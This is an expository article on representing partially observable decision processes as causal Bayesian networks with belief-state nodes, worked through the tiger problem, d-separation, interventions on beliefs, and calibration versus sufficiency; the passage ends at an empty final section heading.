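# Partially observable decision processes as causal Bayesian networks with belief-state nodes

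## Background: hidden states, beliefs and causal graphs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes repeated decisions in an environment it cannot fully see. The agent may be a robot, a program or a person. Its actions change the state of the environment, and it receives incomplete or noisy observations. For example, a POMDP can model a robot navigating an office building, or a technician deciding when to service a machine whose internal condition they cannot see.

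A causal Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with a table of probabilities for each variable. Such a network can represent a POMDP and include a node for the agent's belief about the unseen part of the environment. Past observations and actions cause the belief, and the belief causes the next action. These ideas come from separate fields and are easiest to learn one at a time.

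### Acting without seeing the state

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by six components:

- S, a finite set of states of the environment;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
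- Ω, a finite set of possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The agent also needs a starting distribution over states and a measure of success. The measure is usually the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at each step.

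"Markov" means that the environment's next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Observations generally lack this property, because earlier observations can contain information about the current state that the latest one doesn't. In many problems the agent observes part of the state directly, such as its own position, and *hidden state* then refers only to the rest.

The running example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to illustrate good behaviour in a POMDP. An agent stands before two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open a door immediately or take a small penalty to listen first.

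| Action | Reward if the tiger is on the left | Reward if the tiger is on the right | What the agent then hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | the tiger on its true side 85% of the time, on the wrong side 15% |
| Open the left door | −100 | +10 | left or right at random |
| Open the right door | +10 | −100 | left or right at random |

Listening does not move the tiger. Opening either door ends the round, and the next round starts with the tiger behind a random door.

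With no information, opening a door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so listening, which has a reward of −1, is clearly better. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than the −1 for listening again. A second sound from the left raises the probability to about 0.97 and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door to about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two observations cancel and the probability returns to 0.5.

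This is why the latest observation is usually not enough to act on. Suppose an agent has just heard the tiger on the left. If the previous sound also came from the left, opening the right-hand door is a good bet, but if it came from the right, opening that door loses 45 on average. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best rule for an agent that starts out ignorant and plans for the long run is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the required difference rises to five.

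Instead of remembering everything it has seen and done, an agent can keep a more compact summary called a *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state. In the tiger problem, the belief state is the probability that the tiger is on the left, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for the past, so no further detail of the history would improve the agent's estimate of the state or raise its expected reward. Keeping only the most probable state would lose information the agent needs. After one sound from the left, the most probable state is "tiger on the left", and an agent that treated this as certain would open the right door, for an expected reward of −6.5.

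Beliefs can change even when every observation is the same. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares with a goal in the third. The other three squares look alike, and a robot starts in one of them with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays in place. If it does not see the goal after one attempt, its probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another attempt with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is probably in square four.

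The definition does not formally distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Listening and opening a door are both elements of A. In general, every action changes the world and gathers information to some degree. For example, a robot that drives into a wall barely changes its position but learns a lot about where it is.

### Bayesian networks and d-separation

A Bayesian network consists of a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started, and a table for each variable. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X. The table for X lists the probability of each of its values given each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete assignment of values:

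P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

In this *product formula*, paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable Vᵢ. If an agent listens twice, the graph has an arrow from the tiger's position to each of the two sounds. The probability that the tiger is on the left and both sounds come from the left is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.36.

The arrows in a causal graph determine some independence relations before any probabilities are specified. The test for these is *d-separation*, where "d" stands for "directional". *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a UCLA causality blog, describes the test as tracing the paths between two variables, with or against the arrows, and checking whether anything blocks them. Every path is made up of chains, forks and colliders, and the tiger problem contains an example of each.

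If the agent listens once and chooses a door based only on the sound, the variables form the chain tiger → sound → door. The choice of door correlates with the tiger's position. But conditioning on the middle variable of a chain blocks it, so an onlooker who also heard the sound learns nothing more about the tiger from the agent's choice.

The tiger's location causes both sounds, so the three variables form a fork (first sound ← tiger → second sound). If the first sound comes from the left, the probability that the second does too rises from 0.5 to 0.745. Conditioning on the tiger's location blocks the path between the sounds, so once the tiger is known to be on the left, the second sound comes from the left with probability 0.85 whatever the first sound was.

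Conversely, a collider blocks a path until someone conditions on it or on one of its effects. Suppose the agent picks a door by tossing a coin, so the graph is tiger → reward ← door. The tiger's position and the chosen door are independent, but they become perfectly correlated once an onlooker learns that the reward was −100, because the agent must have opened the tiger's door.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates X and Y, and they are independent given Z whatever the values in the conditional probability tables.

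The converse does not hold. If listening were right only half the time, the sound would be independent of the tiger despite the arrow between them. An arrow only allows a dependence, and the probability table determines whether there is one and how strong it is.

### Setting a variable from outside

Independences alone do not determine the direction of the arrows. According to the Encyclopedia, the chain X → Y → Z, its reverse X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z imply the same independences. They differ in what happens when someone intervenes to set one of the variables.

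In a *causal* Bayesian network, each arrow represents a direct causal influence, so we can also use the network to predict the results of interventions. The notation do(A = a) means setting A to the value a from outside. To compute the effects, we delete the arrows into A, fix A at a, and leave every other probability table unchanged. In the product formula, the factor for A drops out, and any assignment that gives A a different value gets probability zero. Randomised trials remove the arrows into A in practice. When a coin toss decides who takes a drug, income, education and other factors that normally influence the choice no longer do so.

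Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, illustrate the difference between seeing and doing with a visit to the doctor, an example that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Illness causes visits, so the graph is illness → visit. Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Say 10% of people are ill, and that 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy see a doctor. Visitors then make up 17% of the population, and 8 of those 17 points are ill people:

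P(illness | visit) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

Among those who stay at home the figure is about 0.02. Somebody who took these numbers for the effect of the visit would conclude that avoiding doctors is excellent for one's health. Now send a person to the doctor regardless of how they feel. The intervention cuts the arrow from illness to visit, illness keeps its original table, and

P(illness | do(visit)) = P(illness) = 0.10

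The visit is evidence of illness and has no effect on it.

An agent choosing an action needs to know what will happen if it takes that action, which is a question about an intervention, written do(action). *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) frames POMDP decisions this way and gives the example of a door controlled by two buttons and a light. The light is red 60% of the time and otherwise green. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person should press A, because P(open | do(A)) = 0.6 and P(open | do(B)) = 0.4. But in a record of presses by someone who sees the colours and always picks the right button, A opens the door every time. For a colour-blind reader of this record, the light is a *confounder*, an unobserved common cause of the action and of a later outcome. It raises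 P(open | A) to 1, while P(open | do(A)) is still 0.6.

In all of these networks, the action has a table like any other variable. An *influence diagram* leaves that table blank and represents the action as a decision node, for which the agent has yet to choose a rule. It also has ordinary chance nodes, as well as utility nodes, which hold the rewards. Arrows into a decision node show what information the agent has when it decides. Solving the diagram means finding the rule with the highest expected utility. Once the decision node is given a rule, the diagram becomes a causal Bayesian network again, now describing a particular agent acting in the environment.

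### From belief states to a belief node

The idea of treating beliefs as states comes from control theory and operations research. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) set out the problem, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) cites it as the source of the POMDP. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) considers a process with finitely many states whose outputs are only probabilistically related to them. It shows that, with a finite number of decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities, and it uses this property to calculate optimal policies. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (Sondik, 1978), the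 state space of the problem is the set of probability distributions over the hidden process's states.

Methods for solving influence diagrams, which represent decision problems as graphs, assumed "no forgetting", meaning that each decision depends on everything the agent has observed and done. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so an agent that has listened twenty times in the tiger problem may have heard any of more than a million sequences. A belief state stays the same size however long the history, but it ranges over a continuum. Boutilier and Poole (1996), in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, kept the belief state and used Bayesian networks for the environment, with one set of nodes for the situation before an action and another for the situation after it. Their example is a robot that fetches coffee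 in a world of five yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining and whether the robot has its umbrella. These variables make 32 states, so a plain transition table for one action would have 1,024 entries. The network needs only a few small tables, because each variable depends on a few others at most. The algorithm computes the belief state, which is not itself part of the graph.

Two years later Kaelbling and colleagues presented the operations-research methods to an AI readership, together with a new algorithm. They listed states one by one, which they acknowledged as a weakness compared with representations such as Bayesian networks. Schulte and Poupart added the belief to the graph, so their network has the state variables, an action A, a reward R and a belief B for each moment. The argument in the published version of their paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal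 Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), depends on whether the agent learning from a dataset could itself have carried out the policy that generated it. In the worked examples of the 2024 preprint, the agent's policy ignores the belief because a belief is continuous and awkward to write into a table. The tiger problem is small enough for the policy to include the belief, which is a single number in that problem.

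What does one gain by making the belief a node with its own causes and effects, and by reading the arrows around it causally? Standard POMDP theory has had belief states from the start, and its transition probabilities already describe what actions do. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise notes that a POMDP leaves no ambiguity about causation, and that conditional and interventional probabilities are equal without confounding. An agent with a correct model can solve the tiger problem without a causal graph.

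## Building the network step by step

The network for the tiger problem has five nodes at each time step: the hidden state Z, the observation O, the belief B, the action A and the reward R. A prime marks the following step, so Z′ is the tiger's location after the agent acts. Drawing two steps is enough because the same tables apply at every later step.

### Nodes, parents and tables

Schulte and Poupart describe the environment's state S by several variables and divide them into an observed part, O, and a hidden part, Z. The division depends on the observer. Their running example is a hockey or soccer player deciding whether to shoot. Three yes-or-no variables record whether the player is close to the goal, whether the player is healthy, and whether the goalkeeper is healthy. The player knows their own position and health, so Z contains only the goalkeeper's health. A coach working from match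 data sees the player's position but nobody's health, so for the coach Z contains both health variables.

In the tiger problem, O is the latest sound and Z is the tiger's location. The parents below are for the general case, and some are unnecessary in the tiger problem.

| Node | Parents | Table in the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| Z | none | left 0.5, right 0.5 |
| O | Z | "no sound yet" with probability 1 |
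| B | O | 0.5 with probability 1 |
| A | O, B | the agent's policy |
| R | Z, O, A | −1 for listening, −100 for the tiger's door, +10 for the other door |
| Z′ | Z, O, A | same as Z after listening; left or right at random after opening a door |
| O′ | Z′, O, A | after listening, the tiger's true side with probability 0.85; after opening a door, left or right at random |
| B′ | B, O, A, O′ | the updated belief with probability 1 |
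| A′ | O′, B′ | same as for A |
| R′ | Z′, O′, A′ | same as for R |

Z′ has arrows from Z and A because listening leaves the tiger where it is, while opening a door starts a new round. R also has arrows from Z and A because opening a door gives a reward of +10 or −100, depending on where the tiger is.

O′ has arrows from Z′ and A because the sound comes from the tiger's current location and the agent hears it only if it listens. Boutilier and Poole instead made the observation depend on the state before the action, which suits actions that only gather information. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, one can always convert such a model to the form used here by adding states.

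The arrows from O to the next step matter when the observed part of the state depends on its previous value, as a player's position does. In the tiger problem, the previous sound has no influence on the next one once the tiger's location is known, so these arrows are unnecessary.

The only arrows into A come from O and B. Schulte and Poupart call this pair of current observation and current belief, written ⟨o, b⟩, an *epistemic state*. A policy generally needs both, because the belief covers only the hidden variables. The hockey player's belief, for example, covers the goalkeeper's health but not the distance to the goal. In the tiger problem, however, the belief already takes the latest sound into account, so the agent can choose an action from B alone.

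The agent needs its previous belief, its action and the new observation to compute B′. The action matters because a sound from the left is informative only if the agent was listening, not opening a door. Older observations and actions need no arrows into B′, since B already summarises them. Boutilier and Poole's networks also have an observation node, but no arrows leave it because their algorithm updates the belief outside the graph. Adding a belief node lets the graph represent the observation's influence on later actions.

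No arrow runs from Z′ to B′, even though the belief is about Z′, because the tiger can affect the agent's belief only through what the agent hears. Suppose the agent hears a growl on the left, and somebody then quietly moves the tiger to the right. The agent's belief stays at 0.85 until it hears another sound. For given values of B, O, A and O′, B′ is the same wherever the tiger is. Z′ and B′ are still correlated, through the path Z′ → O′ → B′. If the agent could also smell the tiger, the smell would belong in O′, and there would still be no reason to draw an arrow from Z′ to B′. As Schulte and Poupart point out, an agent can therefore carry out a policy based on its beliefs about things it cannot see.

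### Updating the belief

The table for B′ leaves nothing to chance. For each combination of its parents' values, one new belief has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. That belief is

b′(z′) = α P(o′ | z′, o, a) × Σ_z P(z′ | z, o, a) b(z)

where α is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum over z is a prediction of the hidden state after the action. The factor in front of it adjusts the prediction according to how probable each value of z′ makes the new observation.

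For the belief to be correct, b′(z′) must equal the probability of z′ given everything the agent has observed and done. Let h be the history of observations and actions up to the current observation o, before the agent chooses a. Schulte and Poupart's derivation then runs as follows:

1. Apply Bayes' rule to the new observation: P(z′ | h, a, o′) = α P(o′ | z′, h, a) P(z′ | h, a).
2. Split the prediction by the previous hidden state: P(z′ | h, a) = Σ_z P(z′ | z, h, a) P(z | h, a).
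3. Use the Markov property to replace h with o in P(o′ | z′, h, a) and P(z′ | z, h, a).
4. Replace P(z | h, a) with P(z | h), which is the old belief b(z). This step needs an executable policy.

An *executable policy* uses only information available to the agent running it. Given the history h, its choice of action a doesn't depend on the hidden state z, so π(a | z, h) = π(a | h). By Bayes' rule, P(z | h, a) is proportional to π(a | z, h) P(z | h). For an executable policy, the factor π is the same for every z and cancels in the normalization, so P(z | h, a) = P(z | h).

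This can fail, for example, when a zookeeper knows where the tiger is, listens if it is on the left, and opens the left-hand door if it is on the right. An onlooker who knows this habit can be sure the tiger is on the left as soon as the zookeeper listens. But the update formula doesn't use the information in the zookeeper's choice. Starting from 0.5, it gives a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left after a growl from the left, and 0.15 after one from the right. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same replacement without comment, which is safe in their setting because the policy's only input is the agent's belief.

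For the tiger problem, let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction is just the old belief. Starting from 0.5, a growl on the left gives a weight of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 to the left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 to the right. Dividing by their total gives

b′ = 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.075) = 0.85

If the agent listens again and hears another growl on the left, the weights are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the next belief is

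0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.97

If the agent opens a door instead, both the tiger's new location and the sound are random, so the belief returns to 0.5 whatever it was before.

Each growl on the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl on the right divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on how many more growls the agent has heard on one side than on the other since the round began, which is why Kaelbling and colleagues could state the best long-run policy in terms of a difference of two growls.

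The prediction matters more when the hidden state changes. In Kaelbling and colleagues' row of four squares, the predicted probabilities after the robot's first attempt to go east are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot does not see the goal, which rules out square three. Dividing the other three probabilities by their total, 0.667, gives the updated belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

### The dynamic decision network

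Schulte and Poupart call their network a *dynamic decision network*, following Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. "Dynamic influence diagram" is another name for it, but they prefer a term that emphasises that the network is a kind of causal Bayesian network. Its variables are S, A, R and B and their successors S′, A′, R′ and B′, and the definition makes three assumptions about the arrows:

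- No arrow runs from the next time step back to the current one.
- No arrow runs from a reward to another variable in the same step.
- Within a step, an action has no arrows to anything except the reward.

These three rules order the variables but do not fully determine the arrows. They allow an arrow from R to B′, which an agent would need if it learned from its rewards. A reward of −100 reveals where the tiger was, although by then the tiger has moved. The rules also allow an arrow directly from the hidden state to the belief or to the action. Further information about what the agent can observe and how it forms its beliefs excludes those arrows.

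The rule about actions fails when an action affects an observation in the same time step. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. If the time steps are long enough for braking and the light to fall into the same step, the graph needs an arrow from A to part of O. The light then cannot also influence that action, either directly or through the belief, because the arrows would form a loop.

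Conditioning on the whole observation now means conditioning on an effect of the action. When the light is on, the driver is almost certainly braking. But switching on the light from outside doesn't make anybody brake, so P(brake | do(light on)) equals P(brake), which is much lower. De Haan and colleagues use the example to show how a program that learns by copying a driver can go wrong. If its camera image includes the dashboard, it may learn to brake only when the light is already on. That rule fits the recorded driving almost perfectly but fails on the road.

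Schulte and Poupart suggest removing the effects of an action from what the imitator observes. They consider it a more fundamental remedy to imitate what the driver would do if somebody set the observations from outside. They use the rule about actions to simplify their proofs, but their main conclusions hold without it.

Shorter time steps would move the light into the next step and restore the rule, but they wouldn't fix the imitator's problem. The light would then record the previous action, which is often the same as the current one. De Haan and colleagues tested this kind of situation by adding the previous action to the input in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the network with the extra input was better at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen but worse at playing the game.

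*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes similar failures since then, including driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Some researchers attribute these failures to covariate shift, in which a copy encounters situations that differ from its training data, rather than to causal confusion. The paper considers the hazard unsolved under either explanation, because nobody has shown that a fix for one case transfers to another.

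### Adding a policy

A POMDP supplies the tables for the state, observations and rewards, and the update formula supplies the table for the belief. The POMDP does not specify the tables for A and A′, so the result so far is an influence diagram. The action is not yet a random variable, and we cannot yet calculate how likely the agent is to open the right-hand door at its third decision.

Suppose the agent opens the right-hand door when its belief in "left" is at least 0.95, opens the left-hand door when that belief is at most 0.05, and otherwise listens. This rule fills in the missing tables. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 will listen twice. With probability 0.3725 it hears both growls on the left and opens the right-hand door at its third decision. With probability 0.3725 it hears both on the right and opens the left-hand door. With probability 0.255 it hears one on each side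 and listens again.

The same is true when the agent can see the whole state. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) describe in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* how a decision process becomes a Markov chain only when combined with a policy. One can then calculate the probability of a sequence of states and actions by multiplying the transition and action probabilities. In Schulte and Poupart's terms, a network with all its tables filled in specifies both an environment and a *network policy*. To model a different agent with the same observations and beliefs in the same environment, one changes only the tables for A and A′.

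The table for B′ can stay as it is because π does not appear in the update formula. A modeller can therefore include the belief node, with its full table, before choosing a policy. The beliefs will be correct for any policy the agent can execute, but might be wrong for a policy like the zookeeper's.

### Alternatives to a belief node

A modeller can leave out the belief node and instead draw arrows to each action from every earlier observation and action. This keeps everything the agent might need, without assuming how it reasons or requiring it to know the environment's probabilities. The drawback is the size of each action's table, which needs a row for every possible history. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in *Partially Observable Decision Processes*, notes that the method works only when the history is short or someone truncates it.

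A long history also gives an imitator more opportunities to pick up the wrong pattern. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulation in which one of two otherwise identical networks received the car's recent path as input. The network with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had almost twice as many collisions on average.

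The entire history may not be necessary. *Integrating Causal DAGs in Deep RL*, by Xu, Maasch and Gan, starts from a causal graph of the observed variables over time and gives a procedure for constructing the smallest state that provably has the Markov property. How much of the history can be dropped depends on the problem. In the tiger problem, every growl since the last opened door is evidence about where the tiger is now, so no fixed number of recent observations is enough.

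Other diagrams leave out the agent's memory. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, represents a POMDP as a structural causal model, which replaces each probability table with a deterministic function and a random input. Its variables at each step are the observation, state, action and reward. This simple diagram is enough to describe the environment, but the modeller still has to decide what the action depends on. If the action's only parent is the latest observation, the agent ignores everything that happened earlier. In the tiger problem, no fixed rule with this limit does better than listening forever, which loses 1 per step, because opening a door after a single growl loses 6.5 on average. An agent that waits until it has heard two more growls from one door than the other gains about 4 per round, after subtracting the penalty for listening.

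Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness can help an agent without memory, since it may otherwise repeat the same mistake in every place that looks the same. An arrow from the state to the action would avoid this problem, but the network would then describe an agent that can observe the hidden state, which in the tiger example is the tiger's location.

A memory node M lies between these extremes. It can have the same parents as a belief node (its own previous value, the last action and the new observation), but its value need not be a probability distribution. In a recurrent neural network, for example, M is a list of numbers that the network updates at each step using a learned rule. Schulte and Poupart compare belief states to these internal summaries. The network can learn such a summary without being given the environment's probabilities, but the numbers may be hard to interpret,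 and training doesn't guarantee that they retain everything the agent needs.

Sometimes a very small memory is enough. A counter that runs from −2 to 2 can carry out the best long-run policy for the tiger problem. Kaelbling and colleagues extracted finite memories like this from the solutions of some POMDPs. Finding one from scratch is harder. The textbook describes a general search over what to remember and how to act on it, with whole histories and belief states as special cases, and calls the search space enormous.

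A belief node has a clear interpretation and a known update rule, but its values are continuous. With n hidden states, a belief consists of n − 1 independent numbers between 0 and 1. The tiger problem needs only one, while Boutilier and Poole's coffee robot, with 32 states, would need 31 if all of them were hidden. A table can't list every possible belief, so the policy has to be a formula or a division of the belief space into regions, such as those separated by the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.95.

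From a known starting point, an agent with finitely many actions and observations can reach only finitely many beliefs in a given number of steps. In the tiger problem, the number of beliefs is small because many histories lead to the same one. In other problems, almost every history may produce a different belief, so the number of beliefs grows as fast as the number of histories. The agent also needs the environment's probabilities to update its belief, and in large problems it has to approximate the result. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues find no computational advantage in treating beliefs as states, but they see a conceptual benefit because results and methods for fully observed decision processes also apply to beliefs.

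## What the belief node guarantees, and what its arrows do not show

An exact belief node has two useful properties. Once an onlooker knows the agent's belief, learning the tiger's location doesn't help predict what the agent will do, and learning the history of growls doesn't help predict where the tiger is. The first property follows from the arrows alone, but the second, usually called *sufficiency*, depends on the numbers in the belief node's table.

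### The action and the hidden state

In the tiger problem, the action's only parent is the belief. Let h again be the history of observations and earlier actions. The product formula multiplies the probability of everything before the action, P(z, h, b), by the action's own table, π(a | b). Dividing by P(z, h, b) gives

P(a | z, h, b) = π(a | b)

Neither z nor h appears on the right, so the action is independent of both, given the belief. Tracing the paths gives the same result. A path between Z and A either enters A through B and is blocked by conditioning on B, or leaves A along an outgoing arrow and is blocked at a collider such as the reward. If the action also depends on the current observation, as the hockey player's does, one has to condition on that observation too.

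The derivation never uses the table for B. Suppose an agent confuses left and right, so that a growl on the left lowers its belief in "left" to 0.15. An onlooker who knows about the mix-up will infer from a belief of 0.15 that there is an 85% chance the tiger is on the left. Learning which action the agent chose still does not change that estimate.

### Why an exact belief can replace the history

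Sufficiency means that P(z | h, b) = P(z | b), which the graph does not imply. An arrow runs directly from the tiger's location to the sound, which is part of the history, so there is no variable between them to condition on. Earlier sounds also connect to the tiger's present location through its past locations, which nobody observes. Conditioning on the belief blocks none of these paths, because the belief lies downstream of the sounds.

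The proof instead relies on the exact update, which ensures that the belief after history h equals P(z | h):

1. The history determines the belief, so adding the belief to the history changes nothing: P(z | h, b) = P(z | h) = b(z).
2. An onlooker who knows only the belief has to average over all the histories that lead to it: P(z | b) = Σ_h P(h | b) P(z | h).
3. Each of those histories has the same posterior, b(z), so the average is also b(z).

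For example, an agent may reach a belief of 0.85 by hearing one growl on the left, or by hearing growls on the left, then the right, then the left again. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 in both cases, so it doesn't matter which of the two happened.

Changing the table can destroy this property even if the arrows stay the same. Suppose a forgetful agent assigns 0.85 to whichever side the last growl came from, regardless of what it believed before. This is a simple case of the approximate belief in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which uses only the last L observations and actions, together with an assumed prior. Here L is 1 and the prior is 0.5. The agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 after two growls on the left, and also after a growl on the right followed by one on the left. But the actual probability is 0.97 after the first sequence and 0.5 after the second,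 so the history matters even when the agent's belief is known.

Still, if this agent keeps listening, the tiger is on the left 85% of the times that the agent's belief is 0.85. Its beliefs are *calibrated*, meaning they match the frequencies, but they are not sufficient. Checking an agent's stated probabilities against outcomes would not reveal the problem.

For planning, a summary of the past has to predict both rewards and its own future values. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call it an *information state* if the expected reward and the probabilities of its next value depend on the history only through its current value and the action. The exact belief qualifies. In the notation of the POMDP tables,

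E[R | h, a] = Σ_z b(z) R(z, a)

P(o′ | h, a) = Σ_z′ O(z′, a, o′) Σ_z T(z, a, z′) b(z)

and the next belief is a function of b, a and o′. Both equations rely on P(z | h, a) = b(z). They therefore need an executable policy as well as an exact belief.

An agent whose memory is an information state can act optimally by following a fixed rule based on that memory. Sinha and Mahajan give an example in which a fixed rule does worse because the agent's memory is not an information state. The agent moves along a row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. An agent that remembers its actions always knows where it is, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it can earn a total of 10. If the agent sees only which of two colours its cell has, the best fixed deterministic rule earns about 4.0.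 Adding a clock would let the agent earn 10 again, because the correct sequence of actions never changes.

### The limits of d-separation

D-separation does not detect sufficiency, and no other graphical test could. According to *d-Separation* (2013), any independence that d-separation misses fails for some choice of tables on the same graph. The forgetful agent's table is one such choice.

The test can find more independences if we specify which nodes are deterministic. *Causal Networks* (2013) describes an extension in which a path is also blocked if the conditioning variables determine one of the nodes on it. The algorithm in *Bayes-Ball* (2013) treats a deterministic node as observed once all its parents are, and applies this rule repeatedly. In the tiger network, the first observation determines the first belief. That belief, the next action and the next growl then determine the second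 belief, and so on. The algorithm can therefore show that the belief adds nothing to a complete history. It can't show that the history adds nothing once the belief is known, because a belief of 0.85 does not determine which growls the agent heard.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that no other arrangement of arrows can represent both facts. Its example is a list of numbers, the mean of the list, and a noisy measurement of the mean. The measurement is independent of the list given the mean, and independent of the mean given the list, but it does depend on the list and the mean taken together. Under the rules of d-separation, the first two facts would imply that the measurement is independent of both together, so no graph can represent all three correctly.

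The same pattern holds for the history, the exact belief and the tiger's location, and for the history, the belief and the action. Garrabrant and colleagues propose replacing the graph with a set of independent factors and computing every variable from them. Their independence test then applies to any function of those factors. In practice, someone who keeps the graph can draw the belief node as usual and state separately that its table is exact.

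### Setting a belief from outside

An exact belief is good evidence about the hidden state. On the occasions when an agent has listened until its belief in "left" is 0.97, the tiger really is on the left 97% of the time:

P(tiger left | B = 0.97) = 0.97

Now suppose somebody writes 0.97 into the agent's memory at the start of a round, before it has heard anything. Schulte and Poupart point out that their definition of an intervention applies to every variable in a network, not only to actions. Here, do(B = 0.97) removes the arrows into B and leaves the tiger's table unchanged, so

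P(tiger left | do(B = 0.97)) = P(tiger left) = 0.5

The agent still uses its belief as usual, so it opens the right-hand door and expects a reward of about +6.7. Its true expected reward is −45, the same as for opening a door at random. The belief is no longer exact because the intervention removed the table that made it exact. The action is still independent of the tiger's location given the belief, but this does not help the agent.

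An onlooker who knew that the agent had already heard a growl on the left would put the probability at 0.85, whatever number someone wrote into the agent's memory. In general, P(z | h, do(B = b)) = P(z | h).

The effects of tampering can last. Two growls on the left would produce a belief of 0.97, so an agent with that belief implanted goes on as if it had heard two extra growls. If it listens again and hears a growl on the right, its belief falls to 0.85 instead of the correct 0.15. Opening a door clears the error by starting a new round. An implanted belief of exactly 1 is worse, because Bayes' rule can never raise the other side's probability above zero, however many growls the agent hears from there.

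Somebody could also deceive the agent by playing recordings of a growl, which sets the observations and leaves the belief table intact. Two recordings from the left raise the agent's belief that the tiger is there to 0.97 through the usual update. The tiger is still equally likely to be behind either door, so opening the right-hand one still has an expected reward of −45.

### An agent with the wrong model

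A belief can be wrong without any tampering. Schulte and Poupart treat the network as the agent's current model, which may not match the environment. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) makes this distinction explicit by writing bᶿ for the belief that follows from assumed parameters θ and b for the true belief.

An overconfident agent might update its belief as if its hearing were 95% accurate, when the sounds actually follow the 85% table. After one growl on the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.95, and it expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5 from opening the right-hand door. The true expected value is still −6.5.

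The table below compares its beliefs in "left" with those of the exact and forgetful agents.

| Growls heard | Exact agent | Forgetful agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.997 |
| right, left | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| left, right, left | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The overconfident agent's beliefs are miscalibrated but sufficient, because each corresponds to exactly one correct belief. Sufficiency requires only that histories with different posteriors lead to different beliefs. A designer who knew the true accuracy could tell this agent to open a door only when its belief in one side exceeds 0.99. The agent would then follow the best long-run policy, which is to wait until one side leads by two growls.

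How much the error reduces the agent's reward depends on how the agent chooses its actions. With the earlier rule of opening a door at a belief of 0.95, the overconfident agent opens one after a single growl and loses 7.5 per round on average, including the penalty for listening. An exact agent with the same rule gains about 4. But if the overconfident agent planned ahead within the round, it would listen again, because it would estimate that waiting for a lead of two growls is worth about 8.5 from that point, compared with 4.5 for opening a door immediately. It would then act as well as the exact agent, though it would still overestimate the reward from opening each door.

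Too little confidence is less harmful here. An agent that assumes its hearing is 65% accurate would wait until it had heard five more growls from one side than the other, as in Kaelbling and colleagues' solution for that case. If its hearing is really 85% accurate, it listens about seven times per round and still gains about 2.8.

### Approximating the belief

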